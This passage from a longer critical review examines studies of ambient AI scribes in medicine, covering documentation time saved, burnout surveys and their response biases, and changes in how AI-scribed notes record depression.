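The "other adopters" group is also a mixture, because it includes 452 clinicians whose use the researchers could not measure after some vendors did not supply the data. The often-quoted finding that only 32 percent of adopters were heavy users comes from counting all 452 as light users. Among the 1,357 adopters with known use, 43 percent were heavy users.

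The differences in time saved between groups of clinicians partly reflect how long each group spent on documentation beforehand. Women saved 19.9 minutes and men 10.8, but women started with 3.09 hours of documentation and men with 2.11, so the savings were 10.7 and 8.5 percent. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes, or about 15 percent, and surgeons saved 7 minutes. The largest estimate, 94 minutes, comes from only 37 residents (doctors in specialist training).

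The extra half-visit per week with the scribe appears to reflect a smaller decline in visits rather than an increase. The raw average of weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among non-adopters.

The researchers estimated revenue by multiplying each clinician's billed visits at each level of complexity by Medicare's 2025 rates. Adopters brought in about $167 more per month than they otherwise would have (interval $87 to $248). That is $79 for each of roughly two extra visits a month, so the extra visits alone might account for the increase. The researchers suggest that higher billing codes may also have contributed. They call the estimate conservative, but it does not subtract the cost of the scribe.

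### Per day, per visit or per eight hours

A saving expressed per eight scheduled hours is easy to misquote. In May 2026, 2 Minute Medicine, a news service for clinicians, summarised the study under a headline saying that scribes cut documentation by 16 minutes per encounter. This is impossible on the study's figures, because adopters began with 161 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. At 16 minutes per encounter, a clinician who saw 20 patients in that time would save 320 minutes, about twice as long as the notes had taken.

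If clinicians see two or three patients an hour, the actual saving is between 40 seconds and one minute per visit.

*AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, one of the participating health systems, describes the savings as "daily". That is right for someone with eight hours of appointments every day, but few academic clinicians have that many, because they also teach, do research or look after inpatients. Adopters averaged 28 visits a week before the rollout. At two or three patients an hour, that is 9 to 14 scheduled hours, so the scribe would save them about 20 to 30 minutes a week.

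The same kind of scaling appears in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a University of Chicago study of a three-month pilot in 2024. Clinicians who used the scribe spent 2.4 fewer minutes in the record per appointment than comparable non-users. The researchers multiplied this by 20 patients to get 48 minutes a day, "close to an hour". But clinicians in the pilot averaged 105 appointments a month, or about five per working day, which makes the saving about 12 minutes a day.

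### Where the saved minutes went

At the five centres, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes and total record time by 13.4. Documentation is part of total record time, so the gap suggests that clinicians spent about 2.6 of the saved minutes on other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest this work may have included checking documentation for accuracy, answering patients' messages, dealing with test results and reading charts, but they did not measure any of these separately.

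The 2.6-minute gap is a rough figure because the two estimates come from separate models and their confidence intervals overlap. The true gap could be zero or several times larger. In the raw averages the gap is reversed, with adopters' total record time falling by 26 minutes relative to non-adopters, twice the fall in their documentation time. The adjustments change the estimate for total record time far more than the one for documentation time, so the total is less dependable.

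The gap between documentation time and total record time also varies between groups. Among attending physicians, documentation fell by 13.3 minutes and total record time by 8.2, which is consistent with time moving to other tasks. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, total record time fell more than documentation, by 39.3 minutes compared with 27.6. The same was true in the Chicago pilot, where time in the record fell by 2.4 minutes per appointment and time in notes by 1.8. Some clinicians may do less of other record work once a draft is ready, or the logs may count the record as in use when it is only open during the conversation.

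Work outside work, the measure that many clinicians care about most, did not change significantly, but this is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. Before adoption, 48 percent of the adopters' record time fell outside clinic hours. If the 13.4-minute fall had been spread evenly across all record time, about 6.4 minutes of it would have come from outside clinic hours. The confidence interval for work outside work just includes a fall of that size, since it extends to 6.8 minutes. The result also depends on the sites included. Mass General Brigham supplied 5,007 of the 6,772 non-adopters, and when the researchers excluded it, the fall in work outside work became significant.

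Even on the most favourable interpretation, the time saving is small. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's release that time savings of this size are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" reported elsewhere.

Emergency department shifts have definite ends, which makes it easier to see whether work has moved from during the shift to after it. In the Stanford study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians spent 73 fewer seconds per patient on notes during the shift and nine more after it, a net saving of about 64 seconds. Total record time fell by 57 seconds, so perhaps seven more seconds went to other record tasks. The researchers suggest that physicians may have put off some of the final editing until after the shift.

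### The Chicago pilot

The Chicago researchers compared 125 clinicians who volunteered for the scribe with 478 who did not. Because clinicians were not randomly assigned, the researchers used overlap weighting. They estimated each clinician's likelihood of being a scribe user from sex, specialty, experience, past note time and similar traits, then gave the most weight to clinicians who could plausibly have been in either group. After weighting, the groups matched on every trait in the model, but the method could not adjust for unrecorded traits, such as enthusiasm for new software.

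Scribe users spent 15.9 percent less time in notes than the weighted comparison group (interval 10.4 to 21.2) and 8.5 percent less time in the record overall (3.9 to 12.8). After-hours time, appointment length and the number of appointments did not differ between the groups.

Many users saved little time. Median time in notes fell by half a minute among users, from 7.5 to 7.0 minutes per appointment, and by 0.2 minutes among non-users. The average saving was larger, at 1.8 minutes, probably because a minority with very long note times raised it. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than 80 percent of appointments cut their median note time from 10.5 minutes to 6.8. Those who used it in 42 to 80 percent saved half a minute, and those below 18 percent showed no change. The heaviest users also spent the longest on notes at the start, so part of their drop may be regression to the mean.

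The study excludes clinicians who signed up but never used the software. Rotenstein and colleagues included them, which partly explains their smaller estimate.

### Notes finished hours earlier

A scribe can change when clinicians finish their notes without changing how long they work on them. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, followed 14 emergency departments in one American health system from May 2024 to June 2025. With the scribe, clinicians completed notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients admitted to hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for patients sent home. But when the researchers compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with their other notes, the median difference in editing time was only ten seconds more with the scribe (interval from one minute less to a minute and a half more).

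The scribe may still have saved effort. For both kinds of note, the researchers measured editing time only after a first draft existed, so they left out the typing or dictation that produces an ordinary draft, which is the work a scribe takes over. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note, roughly 120 words, or about three minutes of typing at 40 words a minute. The editing measure shows only that revising an AI draft takes about as long as revising one's own.

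Finishing notes earlier may be useful in itself, because the next doctor can read them sooner and fewer charts are left unfinished at the end of a shift. But signing a note six hours earlier shortens a delay, and readers may mistake this for saving six hours of work.

Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and used it for only 8.6 percent of notes. Comparing each clinician with themselves removes differences between clinicians but not between patients. The researchers suspect that clinicians used it more for patients who could tell a clear story and avoided using it for resuscitations, intoxicated patients and interrupted conversations. Some of the notes written with the scribe might therefore have been finished early without it.

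Kashiouris and colleagues also tried difference-in-differences, which needs data on users from before they adopted the scribe. Their only earlier data on users came from two or three pilot clinicians who had written 205 notes, against 248,634 notes in the comparison group, and those clinicians were already using the scribe. They finished notes in 19.1 hours on average, and the much larger group of users after the full rollout took 21.3. Non-users meanwhile improved from 27.7 hours to 24.9. The calculation therefore implies that the scribe delayed notes by 5.1 hours (p = 0.34), although users finished earlier than non-users in both periods. The researchers rightly put little weight on this estimate.

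The Stanford clinicians also chose which visits to use the scribe for, and the research team tested whether this explained the results in two ways. First, they looked at tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders. If physicians had saved the scribe for easy patients, those tasks should have been quicker too, and for the most part they were not. Second, they shuffled the scribe label at random among each physician's own patients 200 times. The average effect in the shuffled data was less than one second, so the 73-second effect did not come from a quirk in the statistical model. The shuffling can't rule out a preference for simple cases, though. Scribe patients were younger and less seriously ill, and 30 percent had video visits, compared with 10 percent of the others.

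### Timing the work directly

Logs miss reading and thinking, so some researchers observe clinicians directly. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used trained observers, who watched 169 consultations from inside the consulting room at Singapore General Hospital. Nine clinicians each worked one session with the hospital's own scribe and one without it. Documentation time meant all the time a clinician spent interacting with the computer before, during or just after the visit. With the scribe, it also included waiting for the software to produce the draft (usually 10 to 30 seconds), checking the draft and copying it into the record.

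Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, a 15 percent reduction (interval for the reduction, 0.05 to 1.5 minutes). Total time per patient, from preparation to finished note, fell from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77 percent of the consultation, up from 70 percent, which adds roughly 50 seconds in an 11-minute visit.

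The researchers conclude that scribes shift clinicians' effort towards patients and should not be expected to increase the number seen. The shift in effort is plausible, but the claim about patient numbers goes further than the data allow. Adjusted total time fell by 0.6 minutes, most of the 0.8 minutes saved on documentation, with an interval from 2.6 minutes shorter to 1.4 minutes longer. The study was too small to show whether saving time on documentation reduced total time.

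*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study with more patients, has the same difficulty. It timed 535 consultations with 12 general practitioners before and after they received a scribe. Documentation took 43 seconds less (interval 31 to 56). The whole consultation was 61 seconds shorter, but its length varied so much that the interval ran from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer. The paper reports this as no change, though total time may well have fallen and the study had too few consultations to be sure. The estimate moved closer to zero when the researchers adjusted for the reason for the visit, or counted only consultations that followed the plan. The study also had no comparison group, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result.

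Interviews with the Dutch doctors suggest why a scribe can reduce documentation time without shortening the visit. A few said that they normally typed while the patient undressed for an examination. With a scribe, they had nothing to type and waited instead, so the time counted as saved documentation was not free for anything else. One doctor used the extra time to deal with more complaints in the same appointment.

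### A 69 percent saving in simulated visits

The largest saving in this group comes from a laboratory study. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto as each saw four patients played by members of the research team. The physicians used a scribe for two of the visits and typed their own notes for the other two. Documentation took up 36.3 percent of the visit without a scribe and 11.2 percent with one, a reported reduction of 69.1 percent.

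The physicians typed for 329 seconds without a scribe and 100 with one. But the whole visit, up to the saved note, shortened only from 923 seconds to 861, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Physicians spent most of the saved typing time on other activities. After the patient conversation ended, they needed 209 seconds to complete the note with a scribe and 155 without, probably because they had a draft to read and correct.

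The 69 percent reduction depends on what counts as documentation. Murray and colleagues counted typing, handwriting and pasting, but not scrolling or waiting for the draft, which they timed separately. Scrolling rose from 10 seconds to 40, and waiting for the draft added 29. If both are counted and did not overlap, the reduction is 50 percent. Including silent reading would lower it further, but the published figures don't show how long that took.

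The set-up also favoured the scribe. Physicians had to treat everyone as a new patient with almost no history, and they could not use the keyboard shortcuts that many rely on to fill in standard text, which makes typing slower than it would be in a familiar clinic. The visit without a scribe came first in each pair, and the patients always appeared in the same order, so the comparison also includes any effect of warming up or of differences between the cases. On the other hand, none of the scribes connected to the record system, and the copying this required would have taken some time.

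### Why the figures differ so much

The studies disagree widely about documentation and much less about total time.

| Study | Visits with a scribe | Change in documentation time | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Varied; everyone with access counts | −10% | −3% of record time |
| *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* | 48% | −16% | −8.5% of record time |
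| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | 18%; the estimate covers only these | −28% (on shift) | about −9% of record time |
| *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* | All, in the scribe sessions | −15% | −4% of time per patient (not significant) |
| Murray and colleagues | All, in the scribe visits | −69% | −7% of the visit (not significant) |

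Some of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. A scribe affects only a few minutes of typing, so the time it saves is a large percentage of typing time but a small percentage of the whole visit. Measured against the whole visit, the results from the Toronto laboratory and the Singapore clinic are only a few percentage points apart. Papers that count only note time also use different denominators. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of six studies, reports one fall from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter and another from 90.1 to 70.3 minutes per day. The second fall looks much larger, but minutes per day also vary with the number of patients.

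The average time saved also depends on how often physicians use the scribe. The Stanford estimate is for visits in which the physician turned it on. By that estimate, a physician who used the scribe for 20 patients in a shift would save 24 minutes, but at the observed uptake of 18 percent, the average is nearer four and a half minutes. The five-centre figures already include visits in which nobody used the scribe, so they are lower.

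Studies differ in how much of the time spent reviewing and editing the draft they count. Observers in Singapore and the Netherlands counted the review, while Toronto's headline number left out most of the reading. Logs fall between the two because they miss much of the silent checking. They should therefore overstate the saving, yet the 15 percent saving from direct observation in Singapore is close to the 16 percent from logs in Chicago. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figures are only loosely comparable because the Singapore clinicians used the scribe for every patient in the observed session and the Chicago clinicians used it for only half of theirs.

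Finally, nearly all of these clinicians wanted the tool. The Singapore study recruited people who had produced at least 30 notes with it in the previous three months, included nine of the 27 who qualified, and let them choose which sessions to have observed. Six of the nine Toronto physicians had used a scribe before. The Dutch doctors were new to scribes but had volunteered to try one. Experienced volunteers may save more time with a scribe than reluctant colleagues would, or less if they were already efficient. The Singapore clinicians had been in practice for an average of 21 years, and the researchers thought they might have had little time left to save.

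## Surveys and the gap between felt and logged time

Most physicians who use an ambient scribe say it saves them time, but it is not clear that those who say so most strongly have the largest drops in logged time. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) matched physicians' survey answers to their record logs at the University of California, San Francisco. The study followed 310 physicians who chose to start using a scribe made by Ambience Healthcare between December 2024 and February 2025.

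About 90 days in, 252 of them answered a question about how the scribe affected their documentation time. In total, 86.5 percent said it decreased that time, with 32.5 percent choosing "significantly decreases" and 54.0 percent "somewhat decreases". Another 9.5 percent reported no effect, and ten people thought the scribe added time.

Logged documentation time also fell on average, from 22.2 minutes per scheduled hour in the 12 weeks before the scribe to 17.3 minutes in a 12-week period that began after a month of practice. The study had no comparison group, so part of the 4.9-minute fall may have other causes. After adoption, each additional 10 percent of visits with the scribe was associated with about half a minute less documentation per scheduled hour. Physicians used the scribe in 58.7 percent of visits on average, so its use would account for roughly 2.9 of the 4.9 minutes if that relationship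 holds down to zero use.

### Matching answers to minutes

The survey answers have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the researchers used an ordered logit model. It estimates an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a more favourable answer change with each one-minute change in logged time. The model assumes this ratio is the same for the step from "no impact" to "somewhat decreases" and the step from "somewhat decreases" to "significantly decreases". An odds ratio of 1 would mean the answers had no relationship to logged time.

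The odds ratio was 0.975 (interval 0.94 to 1.01). Savings count as negative changes, so this means that, as expected, each minute saved per scheduled hour raised the odds of a more favourable answer, by about 2.6 percent. The interval includes 1, so the result could be due to chance.

The predicted probabilities show how weak the relationship is. A physician whose logged time did not change had a 31.1 percent chance of answering "significantly decreases", compared with 42.5 percent for one who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly as much as the average physician had originally spent on documentation. At the average saving of about five minutes, the chance would be roughly 34 percent.

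Perceived and logged time may still be related. At the favourable end of the interval, a 20-minute saving would more than triple the odds of a better answer. Documentation time also varies from week to week for reasons unrelated to the scribe, and this noise makes a real relationship look weaker. The researchers left out the ten physicians who said the scribe added time, because there were too few to model. Including their logs might have strengthened the link.

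A mismatch also doesn't necessarily mean the physician is wrong. The question was about the scribe's effect, while the logs compare two periods. A physician whose patients became more complicated that winter could correctly say the scribe saved time even though logged minutes went up. Still, it is hard to believe that this applies to nearly a third of the physicians with no logged saving.

### Less effort can feel like less time

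Adler-Milstein and colleagues think reduced mental effort may explain the gap. A physician with a scribe no longer has to remember the visit until there is time to write it up, and that relief could feel like saved time. They suggest that some physicians benefit from less effort and others from saved time. The physicians who saved time were mainly slow documenters. A physician who had spent ten minutes more per scheduled hour on notes than comparable colleagues saved about 0.3 minutes more for each additional 10 percent of visits with the scribe.

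Comments from users elsewhere fit this explanation. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a general surgeon who found it a nuisance to copy and edit the draft but called this "somewhat mindless work", whereas writing the note from scratch hours later took more thought. A physician could spend as long editing a draft as writing a note from scratch and still be less tired at the end of the day.

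The largest contrast between felt burden and logged time comes from a pilot at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) gave DAX Copilot to 46 clinicians for five weeks, and 37 of them answered the follow-up survey. Agreement that the combination of patients and documentation left them mentally overloaded fell from 5.72 to 2.32 on a seven-point scale. Logged time in notes fell much less, by 1.6 minutes per appointment after adjustment, or 15 percent, though that is still a useful reduction.

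However, the Pennsylvania clinicians did not think they could see more patients in a day. Their agreement that they could fell from 3.26 to 3.11. If they had believed the scribe freed a lot of time, this score would probably have risen, so "it saves me time" may partly mean "it is less of a strain". People are also poor judges of how long they work. Studies have found this among trainee doctors, and programmers in one trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

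### Burnout in six health systems

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians in six American health systems before they started using Abridge's scribe and again after 30 days. The share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent. The researchers measured burnout with one question that has five possible answers. They counted clinicians as burned out if they chose the third answer, which begins "I am beginning to burn out", or a worse one.

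The paper's summary gives 263 clinicians, but the burnout result is based on about 186, mainly because one academic centre did not ask the burnout question. Among 186 people, a fall of 13 percentage points means about 24 fewer met the cut-off for burnout.

Olson and colleagues also describe the result as 74 percent lower odds of burnout, but the odds calculated from the two percentages fell by only about 41 percent. The larger number comes from a model of how the odds change for an individual clinician, which gives a more extreme ratio than group percentages do when clinicians differ a lot from one another. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reader could easily take "74 percent" to mean that the share of clinicians with burnout fell by three-quarters, when it fell by about one-quarter.

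The way the survey was run probably favoured the scribe. Abridge sent the questionnaires at five of the six systems. Answers were not anonymous, and local project staff reminded people to respond. The follow-up questions began "With Abridge", which invites respondents to credit the product. One of the paper's authors worked for Abridge, although two researchers who took no payment from the company did the analysis. They registered their analysis plan in December 2024, after the surveys ended in October.

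The clinicians also estimated that they spent 0.9 fewer hours a week writing notes outside clinic hours, or about 11 minutes per working day. Olson and colleagues had no logs to check this against.

### Who answered in Boston and Atlanta

Changes were even larger in pilots at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta (You et al.). At Mass General Brigham, burnout on the Professional Fulfillment Index fell from 50.6 to 29.4 percent after 42 days. Among those who answered at 84 days, it fell from 52.6 to 30.7 percent. At Emory, the number of clinicians who said their documentation process had a positive effect on their well-being rose from 1 to 20 out of 62.

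The 1,430 clinicians in the paper's description of its survey study are those who joined the pilots, and far fewer completed the surveys. At Mass General Brigham, 265 of 873 clinicians (30 percent) completed both the first survey and the one at 42 days, and 192 (22 percent) completed the one at 84 days. At Emory, 62 of 557 (11 percent) completed both the first and second surveys. Another 55 Emory clinicians answered the second survey, but the researchers could not match their answers to a first one.

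Nobody knows how burnout changed among the 681 clinicians in the Mass General Brigham pilot who did not respond at 84 days. Among those who did, 42 fewer were burned out than at the start. If burnout among the non-respondents stayed the same overall, the fall across the whole pilot would be about 5 percentage points instead of 22. That assumption is pessimistic, since some non-respondents were surely just busy, but the published data can't rule it out.

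You et al. compared respondents with non-respondents on experience, specialty, gender, role and workload, and only specialty clearly differed. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show whether the two groups liked the scribe equally well. The researchers write that their findings may reflect "more enthusiastic users" and a best case.

Mass General Brigham's press release, *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine*, repeats that caveat near the end, after quoting Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author, as saying that nothing else in the field affects burnout as much. A survey without a control group can't support such a ranking.

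### Other reasons for scores to improve

Non-response can produce a fall even when researchers compare the same people before and after. A clinician who stopped using the scribe in the second week has little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it, and Mass General Brigham's final survey had 71 questions. Those who answer are disproportionately the people the scribe helped.

Regression to the mean could also explain part of the improvement, if clinicians volunteered when their paperwork was at its worst. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* puts burnout among American physicians at about 45 percent in 2023, while the volunteers in these pilots began above 50 percent. A return to 45 percent would account for about 7 points of the 13-point drop in the six-system survey. This estimate is rough because the questionnaires differ,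 and regression to the mean alone would not explain why burnout fell well below 45 percent.

A general improvement in physicians' morale explains very little. By the same review's figures, burnout fell from 62.8 percent in 2021 to about 45 percent in 2023. Even at that pace, it would have dropped by less than one point in 30 days.

The effect of expectations on survey answers is harder to estimate. Clinicians in a pilot know what the hospital hopes to hear, and some may fear losing the scribe if the results are disappointing. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have wanted to please the managers who ran the project. A 30-day survey would also include relief at having a new tool, before that relief had time to fade.

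### Hawaii, where almost everyone answered

Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found the reverse of the usual pattern. Logged time clearly fell, but burnout did not change significantly. They gave Abridge's scribe to 80 clinicians at a Hawaiian medical group for three months, and 79 completed the pilot and both surveys. Among the 45 who used the scribe for at least 60 percent of their notes, time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment. The burnout rate among all 79 went from 59.5 to 50.6 percent (p = 0.34).

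The contrast with the other pilots is weaker than it looks. Burnout fell by nearly nine points, but with 79 people the uncertainty runs from a fall of roughly 24 points to a rise of 7, a range that includes the results from both the six systems and Boston. Harvey and colleagues also used a test that treats the two surveys as if different people had answered them, which makes a real change harder to detect. They used a paired test to compare each person's average score, and that change was not significant either (p = 0.18).

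What sets the Hawaiian result apart is that almost nobody is missing from it.

| Pilot | Answered both surveys | Burnout before | Burnout after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues, 3 months | 99% | 59.5% | 50.6% | −8.9 |
| Olson and colleagues, 30 days | 60% | 51.9% | 38.8% | −13.1 |
| You and colleagues, Boston, 42 days | 30% | 50.6% | 29.4% | −21.2 |
| You and colleagues, Boston, 84 days | 22% | 52.6% | 30.7% | −21.9 |

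Burnout fell more in the pilots with lower response rates, as one would expect if disappointed users drop out of surveys. Three pilots are too few to establish this, especially as they used different questionnaires. A study at Sutter Health in California is broadly consistent with the pattern, though it does not fit exactly. According to the same review, burnout there fell 7 points, from 42.1 to 35.1 percent, and 57 percent of clinicians responded.

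The Hawaiian data also show a wide gap between felt and logged time. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent eight or more hours a week in the record outside clinic hours. Afterwards, six did. Logged pajama time among the heavy users fell by 3.6 minutes a day, from 27.5 to 23.9, which could be due to chance. The two measures do not cover exactly the same people or hours, but a saving of 18 minutes in a five-day week is much less than the hours many clinicians reported. The paper's abstract still concludes that the scribe decreased time in the record outside work.

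Clinicians and patients also differed about attention. Clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Among patients of heavy users, the share who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6 to 93.2 percent, a change well within what chance could produce. Patients had little room to report an improvement because their scores were already so high.

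### What pooling the surveys adds

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combines the Boston and six-system surveys with one from a children's hospital. The pooled odds ratio for burnout is 0.47 (interval 0.25 to 0.86). In a group where half the clinicians were burned out, that would lower the share to about 32 percent. The prediction interval for the next site runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so the share in the same group could end up anywhere from 6 to 79 percent.

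Most of that interval's width comes from having only three studies. The standard formula then multiplies the uncertainty by 12.7, compared with about 2 for a large number of studies. The three results agree closely, so the interval is not evidence that scribes sometimes make burnout much worse. But their agreement is weak evidence, because all three studies surveyed volunteers without a control group and would share the same biases.

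The reviewers rate the certainty of the burnout evidence as low on GRADE, a four-level scale from very low to high. They suspect that studies with disappointing results are missing from a small literature dominated by two products. Their rating may be too high, because they appear to have misread the response rates in Boston and Atlanta. Their assessment of missing data gives You and colleagues a 62 percent response rate, but 62 was the number of people who responded at Emory.

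The pooled fall in work exhaustion, 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (interval 0.12 to 0.58), is also flawed because one of its three studies tested a tool for drafting replies to patients' messages rather than a scribe. The prediction interval again includes zero, running from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33.

Other reviews are no more definite. Sasseville and colleagues found a limited impact on burnout in the early studies. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies, only four of them randomized. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but few studies formally checked the notes' accuracy.

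### How much of the relief is real

Beyond these surveys, randomized trials at UCLA and Wisconsin also support a real benefit, since exhaustion or burnout fell relative to a control group. In the Pennsylvania pilot, Duggan and colleagues asked clinicians how likely they were to recommend the scribe. Of the 37, 13 gave it a score of 6 or less out of 10, and another 13 gave it 9 or 10. Yet 31 of the 37 stopped agreeing that they felt mentally overloaded, so the relief must have extended to at least seven of the clinicians who gave low scores.

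The case that enthusiasm inflates the results is also strong. The largest falls come from the surveys with the fewest respondents, and a vendor helped run one of the best-known surveys. For volunteers, the falls of 7 to 9 points at Sutter and in Hawaii seem a safer expectation than 21, and some of that improvement might have come without a scribe. Colleagues who never wanted a scribe might gain less, and none of these surveys covers them.

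Feeling less drained at the end of the day is valuable even if logged time doesn't change, and a hospital could reasonably buy a scribe for that reason alone. But the surveys so far don't support buying one to reduce turnover. In Boston, the share of respondents who intended to leave went from 24.9 percent before the scribe to 27.2 percent at 42 days. In the 84-day comparison, it went from 28.3 to 26.6 percent. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, though intentions may take longer than three months to shift.

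The gap between felt and logged time matters most when a hospital wants to pay for the scribe with extra appointments. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that asking clinicians to see more patients could cancel the gain in well-being if the clinicians who feel they have saved time are not the ones who have. Of the physicians they surveyed, 86.5 percent reported saving time, but a manager who added visits based on that figure would be giving more work to some who had not saved any.

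## What AI scribes change in the medical record

Other clinicians and billing coders rely on the signed note, so a scribe can affect people who don't use it. Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, examined 20,302 notes from primary care check-ups at two Massachusetts health systems. Notes written with an AI scribe contained more psychiatric symptoms than other notes, but clinicians at those visits were less likely to record a depression diagnosis, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient to behavioural health.

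### More symptoms, fewer depression codes

The researchers started with 5,076 notes from annual check-ups between February 2024 and February 2025 that mentioned the patient's consent to an AI scribe. They matched these on age, sex, race and history of depression with notes from three groups of visits: those with a human scribe, those without a scribe in the same period, and those without a scribe in the previous year. The last group reduces the risk of bias if clinicians who still had no scribe in 2024 were unusual.

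Every patient had filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question self-report questionnaire for depression, scored from 0 to 27. Scores averaged 1.2 in all four groups, and about 5 percent of patients in each group scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to score the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in each of six domains. The domains come from the Research Domain Criteria, a US National Institute of Mental Health framework that sorts symptoms by function (mood, motivation, thinking and so on) instead of by diagnosis. AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. Two of the domains appear below, with the outcomes.

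| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average note length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Negative mood score | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Sensorimotor score | 2.33 | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| Visits with a depression code | 447 | 587 | 604 | 535 |
| Visits with an antidepressant prescription | 275 | 313 | 317 | 319 |
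| Visits with a behavioural health referral | 151 | 133 | 150 | 113 |
| Visits with any of the three | 708 (14%) | 843 (17%) | 855 (17%) | 805 (16%) |

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of any of the three were 17% lower with an AI scribe than with no scribe in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, interval 0.72 to 0.95). With a human scribe, the odds were not detectably different (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.85 to 1.11).

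The outcome is less about treatment than it seems. The abstract lists a "new diagnosis" as one component, but the full text defines that component as any depression code entered at the visit, including codes for conditions the patient already had. The prescriptions must also include renewals, because the codes, referrals and new prescriptions add up to only 650 visits in the AI group, and the researchers counted 708. The codes account for almost all of the gap between the groups. Compared with unscribed visits in the same period, visits with an AI scribe had 157 fewer depression codes, 42 fewer prescriptions and one more referral. The differences in prescriptions and referrals were not statistically significant.

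The groups also differed at the start, despite the matching. In the AI group, 17 percent of patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20 percent of patients with no scribe in the same period. An earlier diagnosis raised the odds of the outcome 21-fold, so even a small imbalance can have a large effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this one explains nearly half of the raw gap, leaving about 80 visits, or 1.6 in every 100. The regression adjusts for the imbalance and still finds a difference, but its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.008, above the 0.005 that the researchers' own correction for multiple comparisons would require.

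Several explanations fit these numbers, and more than one could be true. AI scribes may simply write more down. If a patient mentions sleeping badly in passing, an AI draft may include it, while a doctor typing the note would leave it out as not worth recording. That would raise the symptom scores without giving anyone a reason to treat. Length alone can't account for the scores, because the notes from human scribes were longer and scored lower. GPT-4o may also score symptoms as worse when another language model wrote the note. Castro and colleagues had shown earlier that language models can score notes in this way, but they don't report checking whether GPT-4o scores AI-written and human-written notes alike.

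More complete notes would not explain the missing codes. Castro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may become less active when software takes over the documentation, as pilots lost some proficiency after autopilot arrived. One of the Dutch general practitioners interviewed by van Linschoten and colleagues worried that the scribe might take away the work of summarising a visit, which was part of how the doctor reasoned about it. The explanation may also be simpler. A scribe drafts from what people say aloud, so a well-controlled depression that nobody mentions may never reach the draft, and the clinician may then forget to code it.

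The mix of visits could also be responsible. Clinicians chose when to record, and the study had no information about individual clinicians. In the Dutch interviews, most doctors and patients thought a scribe might make it harder to talk about subjects such as mental health, and doctors noted that they could turn it off. If Massachusetts clinicians did that, some visits about depression would have ended up in the unscribed group. The equal PHQ-9 scores are evidence against this, though a patient whose depression is under control would also score low.

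The 254 patients in the AI group who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 would be the most informative, since their symptoms plausibly needed a response, but the paper does not report their results separately. The study is therefore fair evidence that AI scribes change what the record contains, but weak evidence that depressed patients get less care.

### Eleven scribes against human note takers

Castro and colleagues studied finished notes in the record, while most other research on quality looks at drafts that clinicians have not yet corrected. The largest comparison of drafts comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, where Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded actors playing patients in five primary care visits. For each visit, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the recording. Six raters who did not know which notes came from software scored each note, according to NEJM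 Clinician.

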